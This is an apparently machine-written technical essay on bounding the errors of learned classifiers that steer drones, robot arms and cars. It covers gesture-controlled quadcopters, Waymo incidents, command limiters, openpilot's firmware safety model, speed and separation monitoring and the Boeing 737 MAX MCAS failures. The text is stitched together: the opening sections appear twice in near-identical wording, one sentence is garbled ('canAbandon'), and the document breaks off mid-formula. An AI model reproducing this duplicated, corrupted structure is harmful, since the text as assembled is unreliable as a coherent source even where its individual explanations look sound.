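# Bounding the errors of learned classifiers that issue control commands to robots and vehicles

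## How a classifier's output becomes motion, and what can be bounded

A classifier is a learned model that assigns an input, such as a camera image or a muscle signal, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers build classifiers into the controls of drones, robot arms and cars, where the output class changes how the machine moves. In a command classifier, the classes are orders to the machine, such as "forward" or "stop". A perception classifier labels the surroundings ("person", "closed lane"), and a separate program, the planner, uses the labels to decide how to move. Either kind is sometimes wrong, so designers add limits, such as a speed cap, a boundary in space or a monitor that can take over, to keep a wrong output from doing much harm. How useful a limit is depends partly on where it is applied between sensor and motor, because a limit on the classifier's output doesn't protect against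 errors introduced after that point.

### From a hand gesture to a motor

*Enhancing Drone Navigation and Control* (2025) describes how a Marshall University team flew a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter, by hand signals and timed the steps from signal to motion. A laptop webcam films the pilot's hand. MediaPipe Hands, a learned hand-tracking model from Google, locates 21 points on the hand in each frame, and the program computes nine joint angles and one distance from them. Hand-written rules compare these ten numbers with thresholds (a straight finger has an angle above about 120 degrees) and pick one of eight gestures or "other". The program then looks up the command for the gesture, such as forward for pointing or descend for a fist. A radio dongle sends the command to the drone, whose flight controller adjusts the motors until the drone has moved 0.05 m. Then the loop starts again.

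All this takes about 209 milliseconds. Recognition accounts for 200 of them, the radio for 4 and execution on the drone for 5.

*Aerokinesis* (2026), a similar system built around a DJI Tello quadcopter, uses a trained network instead of the Crazyflie's thresholds. The network takes the two image coordinates of each of the 21 points and returns one of eight gestures, 30 times a second. Its builders filmed the hand and drone together at 120 frames a second and measured an average of 200 ms from the start of the hand's movement to the start of the drone's response. Vision accounted for only about 32 ms of that, and WiFi, firmware and motors for the rest. When other devices crowded the radio band, the total rose to between 400 and 580 ms, so the delay is not fixed by the design and can double for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

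### From a street scene to a brake

A driverless car adds a step between the classifier's output and the car's motion. In 2019 Waymo, a driverless taxi company, released a video of one of its cars at an intersection where the traffic light was dead and a police officer was directing traffic. Futurism's *Passing Through* says the car's display showed a virtual red wall across the road. The wall represents a constraint, a region that the planner's path may not enter, which the software marked after detecting something in the scene. The planner then looks for a path that satisfies all such constraints, and a controller follows that path by steering and braking.

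A command classifier's output maps directly to a speed or distance, which a designer can cap with a few lines of code. A label like "open lane" has no numerical value, so the designer can only cap the trajectory that the planner produces from it. By then, the classifier's error has mixed with the effects of the planner's other inputs.

### Three ways for an output to be wrong

A wrong command is either an order that nobody gave or a different order from the one given. The Crazyflie's builders saw both. The program sometimes mistook a peace sign (the command for backward) for an open hand (up) before correcting itself, and once mistook a thumbs-up (left) for a fist (down). It also sometimes accepted input from a bystander's hand that came into view.

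A missed detection is a failure to recognise something that should have changed the machine's motion. A hand held at a bad angle to the Crazyflie's webcam sometimes registered as no gesture, so the drone stayed where it was. That is harmless for a machine that moves 5 cm per command and then waits, but a missed detection on a road is more dangerous. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on the I-280 freeway while a crew cleared debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car approached the stopped traffic and edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until an officer swerved into the gap. The footage doesn't show whether the perception software failed to recognise the roadblock, or recognised it and the planner found a gap in it. A designer would need to know which happened, because the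 two faults call for different limits.

The remaining kind of error is one of timing, where the machine holds a correct output too long or drops it too soon. *Hand Gesture Recognition for Collaborative Robots Using Lightweight Deep Learning* (Muhtadin, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a gesture-controlled UR5 robot arm that keeps moving in the ordered direction until a new command arrives or the gesture ends. If the program registers the end late, the arm keeps following an order that was correct when given. *Aerokinesis* limits how long this can last by making the drone hover after 500 ms without a visible hand, which is 15 frames at 30 frames a second.

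A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, dropped a correct output too soon. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* recounts findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board that the car stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. Its software then consulted a remote human operator, who supplied wrong information, and the car drove past the bus.

Timing errors don't affect a classifier's accuracy, because the classifier labelled its frame correctly. For both timing errors and wrong commands, much of the harm depends on T, the time for which the bad output keeps acting on the machine.

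### What a designer can bound

The most direct approach is to bound the command. Code between the classifier and the controller can reject any command for a speed above a set limit, without checking whether the command is correct. This does not help when the classifier misses a "stop", because there is no new command to limit.

A designer can also bound the machine's state, meaning its position and speed as its own sensors measure them. The Crazyflie drone carries infrared range sensors, and when one reads less than 0.35 m, the drone backs away whatever the pilot's hand is doing. Such a bound protects against wrong or stale commands and missed detections, provided the measurement is right and the machine still has room to brake.

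On the largest scale, regulators bound the state by approving an operational design domain, the places and conditions in which an automated system may operate. Waymo's filing with California's utilities commission includes a statement and a map of the domain that the state's motor vehicle department had approved on 21 November 2025. A domain can also shrink. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, after several incidents in closed lanes and construction zones, and that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Both steps took the cars away from the scenes in which the software had failed, but neither made any classifier more accurate.

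The last option is to bound the probability of harm by showing that an injury is less likely than some stated figure over a given number of hours of operation. Unlike limits on commands or states, which hold whatever the classifier's error rate, this bound depends on that rate, so it matters a great deal where the rate comes from.

### Why test accuracy says little about errors in use

A classifier's error rate usually comes from a test set, which is made up of recordings that the developers kept out of training. In gesture recognition, those recordings come from a handful of people. If the same people appear in both the training and test sets, the test measures how well the classifier recognizes gestures from people it was trained on.

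Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examines a system for signalling to rescue drones that Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi published in 2021. They filmed six people performing ten gestures, extracted a skeleton of 18 joints from each frame, and reported about 99% accuracy on a tenth of the data. Varga argues that they must have split the data by individual frames, so that every person appeared in both the training and test data. Holding out even one of the six people would have set aside about 17% of the people, not 10%. Accuracy was also slightly higher on the test data than on the training data throughout, whereas one expects it to be lower when the test data are new. Finally, the table of errors was almost empty, even for gestures that involve movement.

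I think that's a strong case, though it falls short of proof.

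## How a classifier's output becomes motion, and what can be bounded

A classifier is a learned model that assigns an input, such as a camera image or a muscle signal, to one of a fixed set of classes. In the controls of drones, robot arms and cars, the chosen class affects how the machine moves. A command classifier outputs an order to the machine, such as "forward" or "stop". A perception classifier labels the surroundings ("person", "closed lane"), and a separate program, the planner, derives the motion from the labels. Both kinds will sometimes be wrong, so designers add limits, such as a speed cap, a boundary in space or a monitor that can take over, so that a wrong output does little harm. A limit's usefulness depends partly on where it sits between sensor and motor, since a limit on the classifier's output does nothing about an error introduced after that point.

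### From a hand gesture to a motor

*Enhancing Drone Navigation and Control* (2025), from Marshall University, is a useful example because it reports timings for the steps from hand signal to motion. The pilot uses hand signals to fly a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter, while a laptop webcam films the hand. MediaPipe Hands, a learned hand-tracking model from Google, locates 21 points on the hand in each frame, and the program uses them to compute nine joint angles and one distance. Manually written rules compare these ten numbers with thresholds (a straight finger typically shows an angle above 120 degrees) and pick one of eight gestures or "other". A lookup converts the gesture into a command, such as forward for pointing or descend for a fist. A radio dongle sends the command to the drone, whose flight controller drives the motors until the drone has moved about 0.05 m. The process then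 repeats.

The delay from gesture to command is about 209 milliseconds. Recognition takes 200, the radio 4 and execution on the drone 5.

*Aerokinesis* (2026) describes a similar system for a DJI Tello quadcopter, but it uses a trained network instead of the Crazyflie's thresholds. The network takes the two image coordinates of each of the 21 points and returns one of eight gestures, 30 times a second. Its builders filmed the hand and drone together and measured an average delay of 200 ms from the start of the hand's movement to the start of the drone's response. Vision accounted for about 32 ms of this, and WiFi, firmware and motors for the rest. When other devices crowded the radio band, the total delay rose to between 400 and 580 ms, so it can double for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

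### From a street scene to a brake

A driverless car has an extra step between the classifier's output and the car's motion. In 2019 the driverless taxi company Waymo released a video of one of its cars at an intersection where the traffic light was dead and a police officer was directing traffic. Futurism's *Passing Through* reports that the car's display showed a virtual red wall across the road. The wall represents a constraint, meaning that the software has interpreted the scene and marked a region that the planner's path may not enter. The planner then looks for a path that satisfies all such constraints, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it.

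A command classifier's output maps directly to a speed or a distance, which a designer can cap with a few lines of code. A label like "open lane" has no magnitude, so the designer can only cap the trajectory that the planner produces from it, and by then the classifier's error is mixed with the effects of the planner's other inputs.

### Three ways for an output to be wrong

A classifier's command is wrong if nobody gave the order or if it differs from the order given. Both errors occurred with the Crazyflie. The program sometimes mistook a peace sign (backward) for an open hand (up) before correcting itself, and once mistook a thumbs-up (left) for a fist (down). It also sometimes accepted a bystander's hand as input when one came into view.

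A missed detection is a failure to recognise something that should have changed the machine's motion. A hand at a bad angle to the Crazyflie's webcam sometimes registered as no gesture, so the drone did not respond. This did little harm because the drone moves only 5 cm per command, but a missed detection on a road can be more dangerous. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on the I-280 freeway to clear debris when a Waymo car came up to the stopped line. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until officers closed the gap. The footage doesn't show whether the perception software failed to recognise the roadblock, or recognised it and the planner found a gap. A designer would need to know which happened, because the two faults call for different limits.

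The remaining kind of error is one of timing, in which the machine holds a correct output too long or drops it too soon. In *Hand Gesture Recognition for Collaborative Robots Using Lightweight Deep Learning* (Muhtadin, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025), a gesture-controlled UR5 robot arm keeps moving in the ordered direction until a new command arrives or the gesture ends. If the program detects the end of the gesture late, the arm keeps following an order that was right when the user gave it. In *Aerokinesis*, the drone hovers after 500 ms without a visible hand, which limits flight on an old order to 15 frames at 30 frames a second.

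A vehicle canAbandon a correct output too soon, as a Waymo car did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* recounts the US National Transportation Safety Board's analysis of the case. The car correctly stopped for a school bus. Its software then consulted a remote operator, who supplied wrong information, and the car drove past the bus.

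Timing errors may not show up in a classifier's accuracy, since the classifier may have labelled every frame correctly. Like wrong commands, they last for some time T, during which the bad output keeps acting on the machine, and much of the harm depends on T.

### What a designer can bound

The most direct approach is to bound the command. Code between the classifier and the controller can reject any command above a set speed, whether or not the classification was correct. This does not help when the classifier misses a "stop", because there is no new command to limit.

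A designer can also bound the machine's state, meaning its position and speed as its own sensors measure them. The Crazyflie carries infrared range sensors, and when one reads less than 0.35 m, the drone backs away, whatever the pilot's hand is doing. Such a bound protects against wrong commands, stale commands and missed detections if the measurement is right and the machine still has room to brake.

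At the largest scale, regulators bound the state by approving an operational design domain, the places and conditions in which an automated system may operate. A Waymo filing with California's utilities commission includes a statement and a map of the domain that the state's motor vehicle department approved on 21 November 2025. A domain can grow or shrink. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, citing their behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones, and that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Both steps kept the cars away from the scenes in which the software had failed, without making any classifier more accurate.

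The last option is to bound the probability of harm by showing that the chance of an injury over a given number of operating hours is below a stated figure. Unlike limits on commands or states, which can hold whatever the classifier's error rate, this bound depends on that rate, so the source of the rate matters a great deal.

### Why test accuracy says little about errors in use

Developers usually estimate a classifier's error rate on a test set, recordings they kept out of training. In gesture recognition, the recordings often come from a handful of people. If the same people appear in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures how well the classifier fits those people.

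Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined one such case, a system for signalling to rescue drones that Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi published in 2021. Liu and Szirányi filmed six people performing ten gestures, extracted a skeleton of 18 joints from each frame, and reported about 99% accuracy on a test set containing a tenth of the data. Varga argues that they must have split the data by individual frames, so that every person appeared in both the training and test sets, because holding out even one of the six people would have set aside about 17% of the group. Varga also points out that accuracy was slightly higher on the test data than on the training data, the reverse of what one expects when the test data are new, and that the published errors were suspiciously few, even for gestures that involve movement.

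The case is strong but not conclusive, because a participant who recorded less than the others could in principle have supplied a tenth of the frames alone. Varga's follow-up, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), tested six language models on the paper. All six identified the same flaw, but the prompt asked whether the results were free from data leakage, so their agreement adds little. Both analyses rely on the published paper, and neither estimates how well the network would perform on a seventh person.

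Other groups have measured that gap by testing the same models on people included in the training data and on people left out of it. Sarkar, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *A HamNoSys-Guided Dataset and Baselines for Fine-Grained Isolated Handshape Recognition*, filmed 15 people forming 160 handshapes from a notation for sign languages. When each person's images appeared in both the training and test sets, one image model reached 86.2% accuracy. On people absent from its training, it reached 45.2%. On an easier task, recognizing 24 letters of American Sign Language, another model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 87.4%, which raised its errors from fewer than one image in a thousand to about one in eight. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, compared 19 models on 29 datasets from wearable sensors and found a median drop of 15 points on unseen people, about three times the typical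 spread between architectures.

The gap can also be small. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) reports 0.967 for a random split and 0.935 for a split by person, on a score that weights all activities equally. *Towards an End-To-End System for Real-Time Gesture Recognition from Surface Vibrations* (2026) reports accuracy above 0.93 on unseen people, for sets of four and six gestures. *Aerokinesis* reached 99.3% on two people excluded from its training data. Perhaps classifiers generalize to new people better when the gestures are few and distinct than when they are handshapes that differ by one bent finger. A developer who has run only the mixed test cannot tell whether the gap is large or small.

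In subject-independent testing, nobody's data appears in both the training set and the test set. The tester assigns each person to a set before cutting the recordings into frames, so all of a person's frames stay in the same set. The test person's data also must not influence choices made during training, such as when to stop it, and Sarkar and colleagues followed this rule. With few participants, the usual method is to train on everyone but one, test on that person, and repeat until everyone has been the test person once. Burzer and colleagues prefer this to a single fixed split, whose result depends heavily on who is in the test group. By that reasoning, the two test subjects in *Aerokinesis* are rather few. Varga also asks for different places and backgrounds where possible.

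Even with a clean split between training and test data, posed gestures still differ from real ones. The Crazyflie's builders tested accuracy with the hand square to the webcam and about a foot away, and found that misreadings were especially common when the pilot switched between gestures. Hands that aren't signalling anything are another problem. HaGRID, a public gesture dataset that is split by person, has only 2,164 "no gesture" images out of more than a million, though a drone's camera may spend much of a flight looking at such hands. A single accuracy figure also counts a missed "stop" the same as a "left" mistaken for "up", so testers tabulate errors by class in a confusion matrix.

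Self-driving cars have also been given a posed test. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had confirmed on closed courses that Waymo's cars could recognise instructions from officers. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet for a software update. Hogan gives two reasons for the recall, one of which is trouble at intersections where a person directs traffic.

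### Stopping distance and a running example

Whatever the error, someone or something eventually has to stop the machine, and that takes room. During the delay τ between the event that calls for a stop and the start of braking, a machine at speed v covers v·τ. Braking at a constant rate a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·τ + v²/(2a)

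The Crazyflie's threshold of 0.35 m comes from this formula. With a top speed of 1 m/s, braking at 1.5 m/s² and a delay of 5 ms, the result is 0.338 m, which the builders rounded up. The delay is only 5 ms because the obstacle rule does not wait for gesture recognition. If the stop depended on the pilot's gesture, the delay would be the full 209 ms and the distance would grow to 0.54 m.

A single imaginary drone will serve for the arithmetic of the different limits. Its numbers are chosen for illustration and describe no actual product.

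| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Decisions by the gesture classifier | 10 per second |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 2% |
| Speed cap | 5 m/s |
| Acceleration and braking | 3 m/s² |
| Delay | 0.2 s |
| Distance to the operator | 6 m |

At ten decisions a second, a 2% error rate means one wrong decision every five seconds on average, or 120 in a ten-minute flight, and the errors may well come in runs. This rate is plausible. *Aerokinesis* reports 0.7% errors at 30 decisions a second, which would give almost the same number of errors per minute if the test result held in flight.

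At its full speed of 5 m/s, the drone travels 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 m during the delay and 25/6 ≈ 4.2 m while braking, about 5.2 m in all. If it is flying straight at the operator from 6 m away when the stop order comes, it halts about 0.8 m short of them. If the delay exceeds 0.37 s, the drone reaches the operator before it has stopped. *Aerokinesis* recorded delays of 0.40 to 0.58 s under radio interference, all above that limit.

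## Limits on speed, force and rate of change

A command limiter is a short program, or sometimes a circuit, that sits between the classifier and the motors and alters any command outside preset bounds. It receives the command but not the camera image, so it applies the same bounds to right and wrong commands. Engineers can test every branch of it, which they can't do with a trained network.

### The steps of a command limiter

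Suppose the drone from the running example is hovering 6 m from its operator when the classifier misclassifies a relaxed hand as "forward", and a mistake in the lookup table has set the speed for "forward" to 8 m/s.

The limiter first clips the size of the command. With a cap of 5 m/s, a command of 8 m/s becomes 5 m/s. Autoware.Auto, an open-source program for driverless cars, does this with one line of code that sets any value above the maximum to the maximum and any value below the minimum to the minimum. The function also returns a warning if clipping changed the value by more than a set threshold, which is useful because a command far out of range usually means that an earlier component has failed.

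Next, the limiter clips the change since the last command. At ten cycles a second and an acceleration limit of 3 m/s², the speed may change by 0.3 m/s per cycle. The limiter therefore sends the drone a command of 0.3 m/s in the first cycle and 0.6 m/s in the second, and reaches 5 m/s only in the seventeenth. This ramp also reduces the effect of very short errors. The steering limiter that Tony Najjar wrote for ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, clips the wheel's position, speed and acceleration. It calculates the acceleration from the wheel's new position and the two previous ones.

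The limiter also has to discard old commands. If the radio link fails during "forward", a limiter without a clock will keep repeating "forward". Designers therefore give each message a time limit, after which the limiter substitutes a safer command. Autoware.Auto, for example, has a setting for the acceleration to apply after such a timeout. The time limit has to be short. If the link fails while the drone is flying at the operator at 5 m/s from 6 m away, the drone travels 2.5 m during a 0.5 s timeout and another 4.2 m while braking, which is more than the 6 m available. A timeout detects only a link or program that has stopped sending, so a classifier that sends a new wrong command every tenth of a second never triggers it.

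Finally, a person can override the limiter. The steering message that ROS documents for computer-controlled cars has latched overrides, so once the driver takes over, the software's commands have no effect until it sends a separate flag to clear the override. The message also has a flag for ignoring future overrides, and a designer who lets untrusted software set that flag lets it disable this protection.

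### How far a wrong command moves the drone

Let the drone hover, and let a wrong "forward" act on it for a time T, after which it brakes to a stop. During the error it accelerates at a, covers aT²/2 and reaches a speed of aT. Braking from that speed at the same rate takes (aT)²/(2a), which is aT²/2 again. The total is

distance = a·T², for T up to v/a

The condition is there because the drone reaches its speed cap v after v/a seconds, or 1.7 s in the example. In a longer error it covers v²/(2a) while speeding up, the same again while braking, and v·(T − v/a) at constant speed in between. The terms in v² cancel and leave

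distance = v·T, for T above v/a

| Error duration T | Distance with a 5 m/s cap | Distance with a 1 m/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 3 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 2 m |

A single wrong decision lasts 0.1 s and moves the drone 3 cm, including the distance it needs to stop. Ten in a row move it 3 m. After 1.4 s of error, the drone can no longer stop before it reaches the operator. It has flown only 3 m by then and may look a safe distance away, but it is travelling at 4.2 m/s and needs the other 3 m to stop. With a speed cap of 1 m/s, the error has to last 6 s before the drone can no longer stop in time.

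The drone's 0.2 s delay doesn't appear in these formulas because it postpones the start and the end of the error equally. The delay does matter if the operator has to end the error with another gesture. T then includes the operator's reaction time, the time to form the gesture and the 0.2 s delay, and the classifier has to read the new gesture correctly. This would be hard to do in 1.4 s, but 6 s is probably enough.

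With a speed limiter, the farthest a robot or vehicle can travel during an error is the speed cap multiplied by the error's duration. Lowering the cap shortens that distance, but a person or another mechanism still has to end the error.

Small errors can also add up. If each of the 120 wrong decisions in a ten-minute flight moved the drone 3 cm in the same direction, the drone would drift 3.6 m without any command coming near a limit. The errors could well share a direction, since classifiers tend to confuse the same pairs of gestures.

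### openpilot's firmware

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai that steers, accelerates and brakes ordinary cars. A neural network on a device behind the windscreen works out from camera images where the car should go. Strictly speaking it is not a classifier, because it outputs a path instead of a class, but the limits around it would work the same way for either. Every command passes through the panda, a small separate computer between the device and the car's internal network. The panda runs its own safety code, written in C.

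comma.ai's *Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control at once, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes how the panda, the device that passes openpilot's control messages to the car, uses a single variable to let the driver retake control. Switching on cruise control sets the variable to allow commands, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake resets it. Until cruise control is switched on again, the panda blocks all control messages, whatever the network outputs. The driver must also be able to overpower the steering. comma.ai asks that this take less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque, which is a pull of less than about 17 newtons at the rim of a 36 cm steering wheel.

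For the second requirement, *Safety* states that the car needs 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways at maximum actuation. It derives this figure from two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, one for lane keeping and one for adaptive cruise control. The lane-keeping standard, *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), prohibits the system from causing a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s². It also recommends that jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay below 5 m/s³ when averaged over half a second.

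The 0.9 s probably comes from the worst case that the wording permits. An average jerk of 5 m/s³ over half a second changes the acceleration by 2.5 m/s², and the whole change can come at once. In that case the car jumps to 2.5 m/s² immediately and rises to 3 m/s² half a second later. By then it has moved 0.31 m sideways, and it reaches 1 m 0.88 s after the start.

At the limit of 3 m/s², a steering error can move a car about 1 m sideways in 0.8 s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on either side, so by then its wheels are over the line and it is moving sideways at 2.4 m/s. If the driver starts to steer back only at that moment, also at 3 m/s², the car will drift almost another metre, though a driver can steer harder than that in an emergency. The limit works only if the driver is already watching the road when the error begins, and *Safety* calls driver alertness "necessary,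 but not sufficient".

The standard was also written for a different kind of system. ISO says that lane keeping helps a driver stay in the lane and that the driver remains responsible for safe operation. Its description of the coming revision says more explicitly that lane keeping is not a driving automation system that reduces the work of steering by providing sustained control. Because openpilot steers continuously, its driver has less to do than one who steers and gets an occasional correction, and may well take longer to notice that something is wrong.

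### Does openpilot's safety depend on the network?

comma.ai makes a strong claim for this design. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or on anything else running on the windscreen device. Functional safety is the engineers' term for the part of a system's safety that rests on its protective functions working correctly. The post invites users to alter the driving model as they please, provided they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone.

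The claim holds up fairly well for wrong commands. If a random-number generator replaced the network, the ride would be frightening, but the panda would still meet both requirements by capping how fast the car leaves its path and cutting the commands when the driver brakes.

However, the same post puts a third principle ahead of those two: the driver must always be paying attention. The panda can't enforce this, so openpilot relies on a driver-facing camera and a second neural network, which runs on the windscreen device. *Limitations*, another of comma.ai's documentation pages, warns that this monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. If it misses a driver who has fallen asleep, the 0.9 s gives no protection. openpilot's safety therefore does depend on a learned model, though not the one that steers.

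The two models can also fail together. *Limitations* lists bright light, such as direct sunlight, as a condition that can impair the steering and also the driver monitoring. A low sun could in principle blind the road camera and the cabin camera on the same stretch of road. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats both a component and the safeguard meant to catch its errors.

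*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* also asserts that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system with an attentive driver, which may be true on a straight road but is doubtful on a curve. A car at 30 m/s on a curve of 450 m radius needs a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² to stay in its lane. If the steering stops, the car is 1 m off its path after one second, which is about as fast as the worst wrong command would take it there. comma.ai also requires that the driver get at least a second to react after a sudden loss of steering torque in a turn, but the panda can't meet this requirement by blocking commands. Nor can it correct a missed detection, such as a stopped lorry for which the network never brakes.

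The firmware can also have bugs. The panda and openpilot each use their own code to work out from the car's messages whether the driver is pressing the brake. When comma.ai began feeding random data to both programs and comparing the results, it found several bugs, including a fault in how the panda read the brake signal on Hyundai cars. Such errors are much easier to find and fix than errors in a network, which is a good reason to put the limits in simple code. The code still needs testing, and *Safety* requires anyone who publishes a version of openpilot with modified safety code to keep and pass the full set of safety tests.

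### A speed limit set by the distance to a person

A fixed speed cap low enough for a robot arm to work safely next to someone would slow the arm needlessly when the room is empty. Industrial robots therefore often use speed and separation monitoring, which changes the cap with the distance to the nearest person.

Ferrari, Pupa and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Multimodal Communication in Human-Robot Collaboration*, place such a limit after a command classifier. Their robot, a six-jointed UR10e arm, fetches food from a pantry on request. The user can name the object and its place aloud, or say "bring me the pasta" and point. An Alexa voice assistant processes the speech, and a neural network classifies gestures from webcam video. A second network turns whatever arrives from both within a two-second window into one command.

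That command then goes to a safety layer, which plans a collision-free path and then changes only the speed along it. Six motion-capture cameras measure the person's position 240 times a second. The layer multiplies the planned speed by a factor between 0 (stop) and 1 (full speed). It recalculates this factor 500 times a second, choosing the largest value that keeps every part of the arm within its limit.

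The limit follows from the distance that the robot needs in order to stop before it touches the person:

S = v_h·(T_r + v_r/a) + v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, v_h the person's speed towards the robot, T_r the robot's reaction time and a its braking rate. The first term is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The two middle terms add up to the robot's stopping distance from the previous section. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

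Ferrari and colleagues use the same relation solved for the robot's speed:

v_r ≤ √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − C − Z_d − Z_r)) − a·T_r − v_h

In an illustrative case, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 3 m/s², and C and the two Z terms add up to 0.2 m. The robot may approach at up to 1.8 m/s when the person is 2 m away and up to 0.8 m/s at 1 m, and it must stand still at 0.36 m.

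The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066:2016 (*Robots and robotic devices*), a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The current standard is ISO 10218-2:2025 (*Robotics*), and its foreword lists the incorporation of the older specification's content as one of the main changes. Speed and separation monitoring now has its own clause, 5.14.5, and a binding annex on the separation distance, Annex L. Designers should take the exact terms and values from Annex L rather than from a 2023 paper.

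The new edition also changes how reliable the limit must be. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, an article by the industrial sensor maker SICK, the old standard often required the same reliability grade for every safety function, while the new one sets each function's grade according to its risk. Ferrari and colleagues report no such grade for their cameras or for the Matlab program that computes the limit. Their pantry task is also a household one, and the 2025 standard excludes consumer products in the home. Their cell shows how the limit works but would need other hardware before it could protect workers.

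The team ran the pantry task once without the safety layer and once with it. Without it, the user sometimes had to pull an arm back to avoid the robot, and when a collision was unavoidable, the robot made an emergency stop and someone had to restart the control program by hand. With the layer on, the arm's speed stayed below the ISO limit throughout. This was a demonstration rather than a trial, and the team did not deliberately feed in wrong commands. But the limit depends on the motion-capture cameras, which are separate from the gesture webcam, and not on the command's meaning. If the system misreads "left" as "right", the arm should therefore stay within the speed limit even though it goes to the wrong shelf.

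That protection fails if the cameras lose sight of the person. ISO's *Robotics* has a second method, power and force limiting, which works without tracking where people are. It allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard, with separate limits for a brief bump, from which the body can recoil, and for a squeeze against something fixed. Contact caused by a wrong command should then not injure anyone, at least if the robot isn't holding something sharp, such as a knife.

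### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the openpilot and robot examples, the limits apply to each command separately. Two air crashes show what can happen when commands repeat. Neither crash involved a learned component. The software followed fixed rules, and the fault lay in its input and limits.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a summary by the ATSB, the Australian agency that took part in the inquiry. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a program that could push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appeared too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

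MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that had not been properly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

At low speeds, MCAS could command up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement per activation, but it had no limit on the total across activations. The sensor's error lasted, and an erroneously high reading could, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, produce "repeated automatic nose down trim commands". Two full activations make 5 degrees and three make 7.5, unless the pilots wind the stabilizer back in between or it reaches its mechanical stop. The movements added up as the drone's 3 cm errors did, but each one was large, and the crew had only minutes to find out why the nose kept dropping.

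KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, examines Boeing's assumptions about how soon the crew would recognise a failure, how they would respond, and how much work it would cause them. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the conclusion that these assumptions were in line with industry guidelines and "turned out to be incorrect". Because of these assumptions and an incomplete review of cockpit effects, the reliance on one sensor met all certification requirements. Boeing had also classed an uncommanded activation as "major", two grades below the most serious, and so did not test the full 2.5 degrees. openpilot's 0.9 s rests on a similar assumption, that a person will notice an error in time and respond correctly.

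Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down a second 737 MAX, in Ethiopia, and killed all 157 people on board, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Regulators then grounded the fleet. Boeing said in its statement on the Indonesian report that the repaired MCAS would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to an erroneous reading, and would always stay within a maximum that the pilots could override with the control column. Limiting MCAS to one activation bounds the total movement it can command. A drone's designer could similarly cap the total distance that gesture commands may move the drone before the operator confirms that all is well.

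### When a limit slows a correct command

The usual objection to all these limits is that they also apply to correct commands. A limiter that treats right and wrong commands alike will slow a correct "stop" just as it slows a false "forward". *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not stop in time if the car ahead brakes suddenly, because its designers capped its braking. The cap has been 3.5 m/s². At 30 m/s a car needs about 129 m to stop at that rate, against 56 m at 8 m/s², roughly the limit for good tyres on a dry road. The human driver can still brake harder than openpilot, but a driverless machine has nobody to do so.

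A designer can answer much of this objection with asymmetric limits, which let the machine slow down faster than it speeds up. Suppose the drone may still brake at 3 m/s² but accelerate at only 1 m/s². With separate rates a₁ for speeding up and a₂ for braking, a wrong "forward" from a hover moves the drone

½·a₁·T²·(1 + a₁/a₂)

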